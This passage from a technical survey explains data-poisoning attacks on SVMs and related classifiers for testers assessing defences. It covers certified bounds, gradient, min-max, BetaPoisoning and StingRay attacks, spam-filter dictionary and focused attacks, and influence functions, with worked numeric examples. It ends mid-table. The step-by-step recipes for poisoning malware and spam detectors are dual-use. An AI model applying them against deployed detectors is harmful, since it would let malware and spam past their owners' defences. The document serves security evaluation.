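The lowest U(w) is an upper bound on the damage. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poison data together, so the poisoned SVM's total is no higher than that of any fixed w within the length limit. With w fixed, rn poison points can add no more than r times the highest loss in F, so the poisoned SVM's total can't exceed U(w), whichever points the attacker chooses. Since the poison points' loss is never negative, the loss on the clean data can't exceed U(w) either.

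For example, suppose w has an average clean loss of 0.03 and the highest loss of any allowed point is 0.2. With r = 0.3, U(w) is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack can make the SVM misclassify more than 9% of the clean examples. If the highest loss in F were 5, U(w) would be 1.53. This w would then give no useful limit on the error rate, and the tester would need to find a better w.

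The points collected in step 1 are the candidate attack. The tester trains an SVM on them and the clean data, which gives a total loss that an attacker can achieve. The worst possible total lies between this value and the lowest U(w). Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so on a large data set the attack's total loss is close to the highest possible. But total loss includes the loss on the poison points themselves. If the SVM fails to fit the poison, part of the total comes from those points rather than from genuine inputs, and the clean loss may be well below the bound.

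The bound certifies test loss only under further assumptions. Training and test loss must be close, which requires plenty of clean data and a limit on the weights. Any filter must remove few enough important clean examples that the SVM barely changes. F must not depend on the points the attacker adds. Computing the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

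They first tested an idealised filter that was given the true centre of each class. It rejected points too far from the centre of their labelled class, measured both in a straight line and along the line joining the two centres. The filter limited the damage an attacker could do on two image data sets: 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish described by 2,048 features from a neural network. With r = 0.3, the certified maximum error was 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, and none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4%.

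Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, the attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% with r = 0.03, despite the same kind of filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the allowed region without moving the classes apart. The certificate was also looser, because the upper bound allows fractions of a word. A poison review must contain whole words, and converting the result to whole word counts weakens the attack.

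The assumption of a fixed region matters a great deal. When the filter estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, as a real one would, the attacker could shift the centres and so move the region. With r = 0.3, the error on MNIST reached 40%, far above the 7% certified for the idealised filter. At r = 0.05 or below, the images were still safe.

Under the idealised filter, the min-max attack also beat both an attack that inserted label-flipped copies of clean examples and the gradient attack, which seemed to get stuck in poor local optima. Biggio and colleagues report that gradient ascent reliably finds good local maxima, but the two findings are compatible because the 2012 experiments placed far fewer points, in small data sets with no filter.

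When the SVM is linear and the attacker's budget is large, the min-max attack is usually better than the gradient attack. It finds the worst allowed point by minimising y(w·x) over F for each label, which standard solvers handle well for continuous features. It also extends to word counts, where gradient steps don't apply. With an RBF kernel, the search for the worst point can stop at a local maximum, and U is then no longer a valid bound. The gradient attack is better suited to RBF kernels and to budgets of only a few points.

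### General gradients and a shortcut for linear SVMs

The central idea of the gradient attack, replacing training with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, isn't specific to SVMs. Mei and Zhu's *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015) sets it out for a broader class of learners. Write v for the learned parameters, J for the training objective and A for the attacker's objective. If J is smooth, the gradient with respect to the poison features x is

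∇A = −(∇ₓ∇ᵥJ)(∇ᵥ²J)⁻¹∇ᵥA

The last factor measures how the parameters affect the attacker's objective, and the other two measure how moving the poison point changes the parameters. Hinge loss has a kink, so the SVM version has to track which examples are margin support vectors. The general method can also get stuck in local maxima. Mei and Zhu described their attack objective as convex, but later told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was incorrect.

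Inverting ∇ᵥ²J takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which rules the formula out for large neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the inversion with back-gradient optimisation, which differentiates through the individual steps of training. Storing every intermediate set of parameters would take too much memory, so the method runs the updates backwards and recomputes each set as needed. Training must therefore proceed in smooth steps, as gradient descent does. A tester has little reason to use this method on an ordinary SVM, but it becomes worthwhile when the SVM is the last layer of a neural network and the two are trained together.

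Cinà and colleagues go the other way and ask whether an attacker needs to solve the two-level problem at all when the classifier is linear. Their heuristic, BetaPoisoning, never retrains the SVM. It looks for the place where examples of the attacked class are most densely packed and puts a poison point there with the attacking class's label. The density at a candidate point xₚ is the average of

exp(−‖xₚ − x‖²/h)

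over the attacked class's examples x in a validation set, where h is the average distance between pairs of those examples. To save more time, the heuristic builds each poison point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusts only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST images with 784 pixels, and about 30 for colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection with 3,072 values each.

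In a two-dimensional illustration, the best position for the two-level problem is towards a corner of the allowed region, whereas the BetaPoisoning heuristic puts the point in the middle of the attacked class. BetaPoisoning still lowered the accuracy of linear SVMs about as much as the gradient attack did, and sometimes more at C = 100. On CIFAR-10, it computed 75 poison points in about 7 seconds, while the gradient attack took 40 to 116 seconds.

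These results don't show that the crowded middle is the best place for poison, because the gradient attack that BetaPoisoning matched may have stopped at a poor local maximum. BetaPoisoning is most useful for checking many linear SVMs quickly, or for modelling an attacker who has similar data but not the training set. Cinà and colleagues leave non-linear classifiers to future work.

### Why some data sets resist

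On some data sets, none of the leading attacks does much harm, even without a filter. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four loss-maximising attacks on linear SVMs, including a version of the min-max attack and two that steer the SVM towards a chosen classifier. The attacks mostly performed about equally well on any one data set, but the damage varied enormously between data sets. The table shows the best result for each data set with r = 0.03.

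| Data set | Clean error | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 v 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 v 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
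| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A tester can quickly calculate the quantities behind the last two columns from the clean SVM. Computing w·x for every input places the data on a line. Separation is the distance between the two class averages on that line, and spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Region size is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x that an allowed poison point can have.

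These quantities matter because they affect the bound U(w). When w is the clean SVM's weights, the average clean loss is low if the classes are compact and far apart, because most examples then lie beyond the margin. If the boundary passes through the allowed region, no poison point can have a hinge loss above 1 plus the region size, so a small region keeps the bound's other term low as well.

Suya and colleagues also derive the best possible attack exactly for a simple case with one feature, two equally common Gaussian classes of equal spread, and a classifier whose single weight must be +1 or −1. If the allowed values run from −u to u and the malicious class lies to the right, the attacker needs only malicious-labelled points at −u and benign-labelled points at u. With enough of these points and a large enough u, the weight changes sign and the SVM gets nearly everything wrong. For classes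 four standard deviations apart, the error would rise from 2.3% to 97.7%. If the sign doesn't change, the attack can only shift the boundary, which does less damage when the classes are well separated.

An SVM with low clean error can still be easy to poison. Suya and colleagues created Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, which cut the clean error to 0.2% but left the SVM just as easy to poison. The clean Adult SVM is wrong about a fifth of the time, yet it is hard to make much worse. Adult fits the pattern only because the table's ratios leave out examples that the clean SVM misclassifies. Including them lowers its separation-to-spread ratio from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. Leaving them out makes some sense, since an attack can't add an error where there already is one, but the ratios are better treated as a rough guide than as a prediction.

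To test whether region size increases the damage, Suya and colleagues let poison pixels exceed the normal maximum of 1 on MNIST 1 v 7, which left the clean data and the clean SVM unchanged. Poisoning raised error by 2.4 points with the normal maximum, 7.8 with a maximum of 5, and 15.6 with a maximum of 10. In another experiment, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. The separation-to-spread ratio fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the increase in error rose to 8.1 points. This evidence is weaker because the ratio of separation to region size also fell.

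Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the result for MNIST 1 v 7 and the gradient attack's success on the same digits, where one poison point among 100 training images raised the error to 15–20%. Suya and colleagues criticise early tests for using such small samples. With 784 pixels and only 100 images, many boundaries fit the clean data, so one unusual point can move the learned boundary considerably.

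Small samples can also make an attack with access to the test data look more effective than it is. On Dogfish, poisoning with r = 0.03 raised the error on clean test images to 31.8%, but the error on clean training images to only 6.5%. The attack had overfitted to those test images, so Suya and colleagues took both error rates into account when reporting their results.

Withstanding known attacks also doesn't prove that a model would withstand better ones. Suya and colleagues calculated approximate upper bounds on the error when no filter is used. For MNIST 1 v 7 with r = 0.03, the bound was 20.1%, but the best attack reached only 3.6%. For Dogfish, the bound was 34.9% and the best attack reached 8.7%. They suspect that much of the gap arises because hinge loss overstates the number of errors, but they can't rule out better attacks.

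The known attacks appear to fall short of the optimum. On Enron, several did less damage as the budget grew, which can't happen with an optimal attack because the attacker could make the extra points harmless. Attacks have also improved since the 2017 min-max attack, which raised the error on IMDB by 11 points. Later work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang raised it by 19.1. More recent work by Gupta and colleagues on linear classifiers studies attacks on single chosen inputs, so it doesn't narrow the gap for overall error. A tester who finds that an SVM resists all four attacks should therefore report the upper bound alongside the measured error.

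## Why maximising loss tends to raise false positives

Most studies of loss-maximising attacks report only the overall error, so they don't show which type of error increased. The usual definitions don't specify the type either. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes the attacker's goal as causing as many misclassifications as possible, regardless of class. It also calls this goal a denial of service, which suggests that legitimate inputs are blocked.

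There is a good argument that maximising loss tends to cause false positives and is a poor way to get one chosen piece of malware past an SVM. The argument holds only under certain conditions, most importantly that the poisoned points are labelled malicious.

### The argument

The attacker's objective is a sum over the whole validation set, so no single input has much effect on it. An attacker who wants to get one malicious input, with a score of 0.2, past the SVM could lower its score to −0.2, which would add 0.4 to the loss. Raising the scores of 500 benign inputs by just 0.01 each would add 5, provided they all incur some loss already. An attack that follows the gradient of the total loss will therefore prioritise raising the benign scores, even if none of the predicted labels change. A malicious input with a score well above 1 has no effect on the gradient.

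Hinge loss also keeps growing as an input moves farther onto the wrong side, so the attacker benefits from moving a whole class. Raising the offset b by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss of every benign input that already incurs loss, and subtracts up to 0.1 from the loss of every malicious input that does. With 300 such benign inputs and 50 such malicious ones, the total rises by at least 25. As b increases further, more benign inputs start to incur loss and fewer malicious ones do, so each increase adds more than the last. The attacker therefore gains more by continuing to push one class than by pushing each class a little.

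The poison's label usually determines which type of error increases. A poison point labelled malicious but placed among benign examples incurs a large loss unless the SVM raises its score, which tends to raise the scores of nearby benign inputs too. Those whose scores pass zero become false positives. Honeypots collect this kind of poison. Poison labelled benign tends to lower scores and cause false negatives.

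### A six-point example

In this example, a linear SVM has one feature, an offset b and C = 1. The benign training examples are at −3, −2 and −1, and the malicious ones are at 1, 2 and 3. Training gives w = 1 and b = 0, so every example's score equals its feature value and none incurs loss. The table shows the effect of adding poison at −4 or +4, with loss and errors measured only on the six clean examples.

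| Poison added | w | b | Summed loss | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One malicious-labelled point at −4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two malicious-labelled points at −4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two benign-labelled points at +4 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| One of each | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of each | −0.25 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The attacker adds one point labelled malicious, which makes up a seventh of the training set. It moves the boundary from 0 to −0.5, closer to the benign examples but not past any of them. This causes no errors, but it raises the loss to 1.6 because three examples now lie inside the margin. The benign example at −1 contributes 0.8, and the benign example at −2 and the malicious example at 1 contribute 0.4 each.

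Adding a second poison point in the same place makes the SVM ignore the feature and give every input a score of 1, which fits all five malicious-labelled examples and none of the three benign ones. The SVM now flags every benign example but still catches every malicious one, so the attack doesn't help someone trying to get malware past it. Poison makes up a quarter of this training set, so the example illustrates the mechanism but not a realistic poisoning budget.

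With two benign-labelled points at +4, the loss is again 6, but the SVM now misses every malicious example. This would let through the attacker's malware and everyone else's, and the owner would probably soon notice that the detector no longer caught any malware. The summed loss is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which type of error the attack has caused.

Adding more malicious-labelled poison can't raise the loss above 6, wherever the attacker puts it. The SVM can always be set to w = 0 and b = 1, which gives a hinge loss of 0 on every malicious-labelled example and 2 on each benign one. The trained SVM's objective can't be higher than the objective at this setting, so the loss on the clean training examples is at most twice the number of benign examples. This limit holds for any C and any kernel, if training doesn't penalise b. When all the poison is benign-labelled,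 the limit is twice the number of malicious examples.

### Conditions that change the mix of errors

An attacker who can use both labels can exceed these limits. In the example, two malicious-labelled points at −4 and two benign-labelled points at +4 reverse the sign of w, and the SVM gets all six clean examples wrong. The loss is 9, compared with at most 6 for four points that share a label. This is a small version of the optimal one-feature attack that Suya and colleagues derive. But with only two poison points, mixing the labels gives a loss of 2 and no errors, whereas using the same label for both gives a loss of 6. The best mix of labels, and therefore the mix of errors, can change with the number of poison points.

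Label-flipping attacks often leave this choice open as well. Xiao and colleagues (2014) limit how many labels the attacker can flip, but not which class those labels come from. They describe the goal as denial of service, but such an attack can cause false positives, false negatives or both.

Class sizes affect both how much poison the attacker needs and how much they can gain. Suppose there are two benign examples at each of −3, −2 and −1, and still three malicious ones. The clean SVM is the same as before. If the attacker has only two poison points and can choose their label, the benign label is much better:

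- Two benign-labelled points at +4 make the SVM miss all three malicious examples, for a loss of 6.
- Two malicious-labelled points at −4 raise the loss to only 1.5 and cause no errors.

With four poison points, the attacker does more damage by labelling them malicious. Placed at −4, they make the SVM flag all six benign examples, for a loss of 12, whereas benign-labelled poison alone can't raise the loss above 6. In security data, benign examples often greatly outnumber malicious ones. If this pattern carries over to such data, a loss-maximising attacker who can choose the label would tend to cause false negatives when the budget is small and false positives when it is large.

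Errors can also appear suddenly in the same data. Three poison points labelled malicious raise the hinge loss to 3 without causing an error, but the fourth turns every benign example into a false positive. A tester who looked only at the error rates after three points would conclude that the attack had failed, so the rise in hinge loss is a useful warning here.

The argument also depends on the SVM having an offset, b. Without it, a malicious-labelled point at −4 has the same effect on training as a benign-labelled point at +4, because each adds a loss of max(0, 1 + 4w). Adding four such points to the original six examples gives w = −0.25, and the SVM misclassifies all six, whichever label the added points have. A tester should therefore check whether the SVM has an offset before inferring the type of error from the poison's label.

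With more than one feature, poison can tilt the boundary as well as shift it. In the earlier two-feature gradient example, moving the poison point up by 0.1 changed the score to the first feature minus 0.1 times the second. A benign input at (−0.5, −6) would then score 0.1 and become a false positive, even though the poison point is labelled benign. This is possible because a linear kernel can be negative, so a poison point can directly raise some scores and lower others. An RBF kernel is always positive, so the direct effect of a malicious-labelled point is to raise every score, although retraining may still lower some of them.

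### SVM studies that report errors by class

Few SVM poisoning studies report false positives and false negatives separately. The 2012 digit experiments by Biggio and colleagues were well suited to testing the argument, because all the poison in a run had the same label, but they also report only the total error.

One exception is *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016), a paper about a defence. It applied Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack to a linear SVM with C = 1, trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. It used 1,250 images of each digit and up to 125 poison points. The table gives its results without the defence. The false negative rates in the last column follow approximately from the other two columns, since the classes were equal in size, and don't come from the paper.

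| Poison points | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 1.7% | about 0% |
| 25 (1%) | 95.8% | 8.5% | about 0% |
| 50 (2%) | 95.7% | 8.6% | about 0% |
| 75 (3%) | 93.4% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 (4%) | 90.5% | 15.4% | 3.6% |
| 125 (5%) | 85.1% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Up to a budget of 3%, nearly all the errors were false positives, and at 5% about three-quarters still were. This fits the argument if the poison carried the positive label, although the growing share of false negatives suggests the effect becomes less one-sided as the budget rises. The evidence isn't very strong, because Laishram and Phoha used tenfold cross-validation and don't state whether they kept poison points out of the test folds, so some of the errors may be on the poison itself.

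The meaning of "false positive" also depends on which class is called positive. Laishram and Phoha consider a login system in which the positive class is "valid user", so a false positive is an intruder whom the system accepts. They therefore call the attack an integrity attack, while other researchers use essentially the same algorithm to cause denial of service. If the positive class were "malicious", accepting an intruder would be a false negative. The algorithm has no term that favours either type of error, so the attacker has to control the type through the choice of label. Comparing published false positive rates requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

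Muñoz-González and colleagues report errors by class for a different model, a logistic regression classifier that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes. In one experiment, the attacker tried to raise the overall loss, using poison points with random starting labels. With 1,000 training images and up to 60 poison points, the attack almost doubled the error rate. Errors rose by similar amounts for all ten digits, though 5 was somewhat easier to attack. Maximising loss therefore doesn't seem to concentrate errors in one class when the poison doesn't favour one.

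In the other experiment, the attacker wanted the classifier to misclassify 8s as 3s. The validation set for the attack contained only 8s, relabelled as 3s, and the attacker minimised the loss on those labels. With up to 40 poison points, the error rate for 8 rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier mistook 8s for 3s. The error rate for 3 rose slightly, and no other digit's error rate rose much. The poison included both 3s labelled as 8s and 8s labelled as 3s, so an attacker can concentrate errors in one class by changing the objective as well as by using a single poison label.

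### An early side-by-side test on a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the dictionary attack, which is indiscriminate, and the focused attack, which is targeted, on the spam filter SpamBayes. SpamBayes combines the scores of a message's most telling words, rather than using an SVM, and labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" almost as bad as "spam" for a legitimate message, because the user may not see the message.

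The dictionary and focused attacks have the same goal but differ in what the attacker knows. In both, the attacker sends emails that the victim later uses as examples of spam. The attacker controls the text but not the label, and tries to maximise the expected spam score of the next legitimate email. An attacker who knows nothing about that email does best by including every possible word, which the dictionary attack approximates. An attacker who knows which words the email will contain needs to include only those words, as in the focused attack.

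For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, or 1% of the total. Using the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The effect on spam was marginal, so nearly all the harm was of one type. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the test and reported misclassification rates at the same budget for four versions of the attack:

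| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most common Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most common Usenet words | 19% |
| English dictionary (98,568 words) | 18% |

The longer Usenet list did better than the dictionary, despite having fewer words, because it included slang and common misspellings that people use in email. The 1% budget is a share of messages, so it greatly understates the amount of poisoned text. With 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, the dictionary version contained seven times as many words as the entire clean training set.

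For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and used a clean training set of 5,000 messages. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word in the target, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the label of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but it is 6% of 5,000.)

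In Nelson's later test of the focused attack, SpamBayes misclassified the target more than 90% of the time when the attacker added 101 emails to 10,000 and knew half of each target's words. Unlike in the earlier test, he fixed the share of known words for every target and used only targets with more than 100 words. The gap between 32% and 90% shows how much the choice of targets and assumptions can affect a targeted attack's success rate.

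The focused attack has little effect on most other mail. It raises the spam scores of words in the attack emails and slightly lowers those of other words. In a preliminary test, a filter that rejects training messages which reduce accuracy therefore couldn't tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, though it caught every dictionary attack email.

These experiments show that an attacker can use false positives to block either legitimate mail in general or one chosen message. They don't show that maximising loss leads to false positives by itself, because Nelson and colleagues set out to cause false positives and assumed that all the poison would be labelled as spam. The attacker may also be using false positives to get spam through. If a filter keeps blocking legitimate mail, the user may switch it off, and then all the attacker's spam arrives. Even an owner who worries mainly about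 missed malware therefore has a reason to care about attacks that cause false alarms.

Nelson also tried poison with the opposite label. In his pseudospam attack, the attacker sends harmless-looking emails whose headers match those of spam they plan to send later, and the victim trains on them as legitimate mail. Counting "unsure" as a failure, SpamBayes failed to identify about 10% of the later spam without poison and more than 80% when poison made up 1% of the training set. Other spam and legitimate mail were largely unaffected. As in the six-point example, benign-labelled poison caused false negatives, but here they were largely confined to the attacker's own spam.

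When the victim labelled the same pseudospam emails as spam, legitimate mail was hardly affected, but the share of ordinary spam that SpamBayes labelled legitimate or "unsure" rose to nearly 15%. The argument would predict more false positives instead, and Nelson calls the result surprising. The likely cause is that SpamBayes scores a word by comparing the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail that does. Adding spam that lacks the usual spam words lowers the share of spam that contains them, so they become weaker evidence of spam. An SVM doesn't calculate its weights from word frequencies in this way, but the result is a good reason to measure both error rates even when all the poison carries the malicious label.

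## Computing an attack on one chosen point

The gradient attack on validation hinge loss needs only small changes to target a single input. Preserving the classifier's performance on other inputs is harder, and sometimes impossible with a linear SVM.

### The gradient with one target

Let xₜ be the target, y′ the label the attacker wants it to receive, and fₚ the score function after training on the poison. The attacker maximises

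A = −max(0, 1 − y′ fₚ(xₜ)) − λ Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₚ(xₖ))

The target term is the loss at xₜ under the desired label. The damage term is the hinge loss on a validation set of other inputs with their true labels, and λ sets its weight. The targeted attacker tries to keep the loss on these other inputs low, while a loss-maximising attacker tries to raise it.

Biggio and colleagues derive their gradient from the conditions that the optimal SVM satisfies, and the derivation still holds when the validation set shrinks to one input. As long as the target's loss under the desired label is positive, the gradient of the target term is

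y′ ∇fₚ(xₜ) = αₚ yₚ y′ [ ∇K(xₚ, xₜ) − Σₛ aₜₛ ∇K(xₚ, xₛ) ]

Here s runs over the margin support vectors, and the numbers aₜₛ solve the same linear system as before, with xₜ as the validation input. If the poison point has the desired label, yₚy′ equals 1. The damage term adds λ Σₖ yₖ ∇fₚ(xₖ), where k runs over the validation inputs with positive loss. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The kernel strongly affects where the poison ends up. With an RBF kernel, the direct effect pulls the poison towards the target. With a linear kernel, the gradient points along xₜ − Σₛ aₜₛ xₛ, the part of the target that the margin support vectors can't reproduce. The finished poison point may therefore look nothing like the target.

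The earlier two-feature example is already a point-targeted attack, because its only validation input, a malicious one at (0.5, 2), is the target. The benign-labelled poison point starts at (0.5, 0) and moves up. When it reaches (0.5, h), an input's score is its first feature minus h times its second, so the target's score is 0.5 − 2h. The target becomes a false negative once h passes 0.25, and at h = 0.3 its score is −0.1. The scores of the three clean training examples don't change, because their second feature is zero.

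### Copies of the target

The attacker can also add copies of the target with the desired label, without computing a gradient. With an RBF kernel, no single point can have a larger direct effect on the target than a copy.

The six-point example shows how copies affect a linear SVM. Its benign training examples are at −3, −2 and −1, and its malicious ones are at 1, 2 and 3. The target is a new malicious input at 1.5, which the clean SVM scores at 1.5. All the poison in the table is labelled benign.

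| Poison added | w | b | Target's score | Malicious training examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | None |
| One copy of the target | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | None |
| Two copies | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | None, but the one at 1 scores exactly 0 |
| Three copies | 1.33 | −3 | −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Three points at 0.9 | 1.2 | −2.08 | −0.28 | 1 |
| Two points at 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1, 2 and 3 |

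The first two copies lower the target's score without changing its label, and the third moves the boundary from 1 to 2.25. With two copies, the training objective is 4.1 for a boundary that leaves both on the wrong side and 4.9 for one that fits them. The third copy raises the objective for the old boundary to 5.4, so training switches to the new one. The attack succeeds, but the SVM now also misclassifies the malicious examples at 1 and 2. A fourth copy would change nothing, because the copies already lie on the margin and incur no loss.

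Whatever poison the attacker uses, misclassifying the target also misclassifies at least one of the examples at 1 and 2. The target lies halfway between them, and the score of a linear SVM with one feature follows a straight line, so the target's score is always the average of theirs. If it is negative, at least one of theirs must be negative too. More generally, a linear SVM can't lower its score in one region without also changing it on at least one side.

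The attacker can still choose how much damage to do. Three benign-labelled points at 0.9, slightly to the benign side of the target, make the SVM miss the target and only one other example, which is the minimum. Two points at 4 also make it miss the target, but it then misses all other malware too. Exact copies of the target therefore neither require the fewest points nor cause the fewest other errors in this example.

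The choice of the weight λ also matters. If the attacker may add up to three copies and uses the six training examples as the validation set, three copies are optimal when λ is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.25 the optimum is a single copy, which leaves the target detected, and above 1.25 it is no attack. A tester who sets λ too high could conclude that the SVM is safe when λ has merely limited the attack. It is safer to try several values and check the target's label each time.

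The same argument applies with more features, but only if the target is a weighted average of other malicious inputs. A file described by thousands of features is unlikely to be such an average, so the attacker can usually change the target's score without changing many others, as the second feature allowed in the two-feature example.

An RBF kernel can make a local change even with one feature. With γ = 10 on the same six points, the target scores 0.16 before poisoning, and adding one benign-labelled copy of it to the training data lowers its score to −1. The malicious examples at 1, 2 and 3 keep scores of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.71, so the SVM still classifies them all as malicious. This example makes the attack look more effective than it usually would be, because the kernel is extremely narrow and the target was already close to the boundary. A wider kernel would spread more of the effect to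 the neighbours.

A defender who assigns the labels will probably label a copy of known malware as malicious, which would strengthen the detector against the target. A near-copy that really is benign avoids this, as in the earlier example of a spammer who first sends a harmless message about watches. A near-copy helps the attacker more the closer it is to the target, but it also becomes more likely to be labelled malicious.

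### Influence functions

An attacker who can alter existing training examples has to decide which ones to alter. Retraining the SVM once for each candidate would identify them, but slowly. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate the answer without retraining by using influence functions, a technique from robust statistics.

They ask how the learned parameters v would change if one training example z counted slightly more. Write L for the loss on an example and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, averaged over n examples. The influence of z on the loss at the target is

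I(z, xₜ) = −∇ᵥL(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ᵥL(z)

Removing z changes the target's loss by about −I(z, xₜ)/n. The product H⁻¹∇ᵥL(xₜ) is the same for every z, so the attacker computes it once and then needs only one inner product per training example. To estimate the effect of flipping a label, the attacker subtracts the influence of (x, y) from that of (x, −y) and divides by n. Differentiating the formula with respect to the features of z shows how to alter an example. Koh and Liang note that, for continuous features, this gives the same attack as the gradient from the SVM's optimality conditions.

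The attacker should again compute the target's loss under the desired label. If the attacker used the true label, no training example would appear to influence a target beyond the margin.

Hinge loss causes another difficulty, because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Koh and Liang trained a linear SVM to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart and compared the estimates with actual retraining for the 100 most influential training images. Using plain hinge loss, the formula considerably overestimated the effects. They then replaced the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth curve

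t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

where s is the score multiplied by the label. With t = 0.001, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.95, and with t = 0.1 it was still 0.91.

Those tests removed single points from a fairly large training set. Adding a full poison point to a small one can have an effect that no local estimate predicts. In the six-point example, the direct effect of one benign-labelled copy is −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25, which would take the target's score to −0.75. But until the copy's weight reaches 0.4, the margin support vectors at −1 and 1 can compensate fully and keep the score unchanged, so an estimate based on a tiny weight is zero. A whole copy actually changes the score by −0.83, which is far from both estimates.

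The effects also aren't additive, since the three copies change the target's score by −0.83, −0.42 and −1.25 in turn. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that first-order estimates can be inaccurate for groups of training points, because removing a group can change the parameters a lot. Their second-order estimates correlated better with the true effects for linear models. Even perfect estimates for single points wouldn't identify the smallest successful set of label flips. Gupta and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for linear classifiers. Influence functions are therefore best used to shortlist candidates, with retraining to confirm the result.

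Influence functions also help explain which training points matter. Koh and Liang trained an RBF SVM on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, then examined one fish picture that the SVM classified correctly. Training images far from it in pixel space had almost no influence. Nearby fish images mostly helped the SVM classify it correctly, while nearby dog images mostly made that harder. An attacker facing an RBF SVM should therefore concentrate on the target's neighbours.

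Koh and Liang used the same pictures to test an attack, but on a different model, the last layer of a neural network called Inception. This layer works like logistic regression on features that the rest of the network computes. The attack nudged the pixels of a training image in the direction that most increased the target's loss, retrained the layer and repeated this 100 times. The changes were too small to see, and the labels stayed the same. The model had correctly classified 591 of 600 test images, and Koh and Liang attacked each of these separately:

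- Altering one training image out of 1,800 changed the label of 57% of the targets.
- Altering two changed 77%.
- Altering ten changed all but one.

These success rates don't carry over to an SVM trained on raw pixels, because the attack relied on the network turning tiny pixel changes into large changes in its features. Koh and Liang offer a more general explanation, which is that the attack moves a training example in a direction in which the data vary little, and the model overfits in that direction. The two-feature example is an extreme case, since the clean examples didn't vary at all in the second feature. Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

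### StingRay

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed an attack called StingRay that builds near-copies from the benign side. It starts with genuine benign examples that resemble the target and gives them a few of the target's features. The attacker works on a substitute classifier, trained on whatever data they have, and follows these steps:

1. Pick a random example that already has the desired label and lies within a set distance of the target.
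2. Copy some of the target's features into it, choosing them at random from those the attacker can change.
3. Discard the result if its negative impact on the classifier exceeds a threshold.
4. Otherwise, add it to the poison set and retrain the substitute classifier.
5. Repeat until the target receives the desired label and the set has reached a minimum size, or until the budget runs out.
6. Abandon the attack if the target's label hasn't changed or overall performance has fallen too far.

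Step 6 enforces a hard limit on side damage instead of weighing that damage against the target's loss, so there is no λ to set. The minimum size in step 5 provides spare points in case the defender discards some.

The attack can work on a linear SVM even though no single poison point looks much like the target, because the target's score is the sum of the weights on its features plus the offset. Each benign-labelled poison point that incurs loss tends to lower the weights on the features copied from the target, and different points contain different copied features.

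Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on two detectors that use linear SVMs. The first, Drebin, detects malicious Android apps from features such as the permissions they request. The attacker added ten of the target's features to each benign app. The second predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from tweets about them. Here the attacker couldn't add training examples, because the vulnerabilities come from public databases, so they posted tweets about similar vulnerabilities with no known exploit, using words associated with the target. In both cases the attacker wanted a false negative and had full knowledge of the classifier.

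| | Drebin | Exploit predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 545,333 | 72 |
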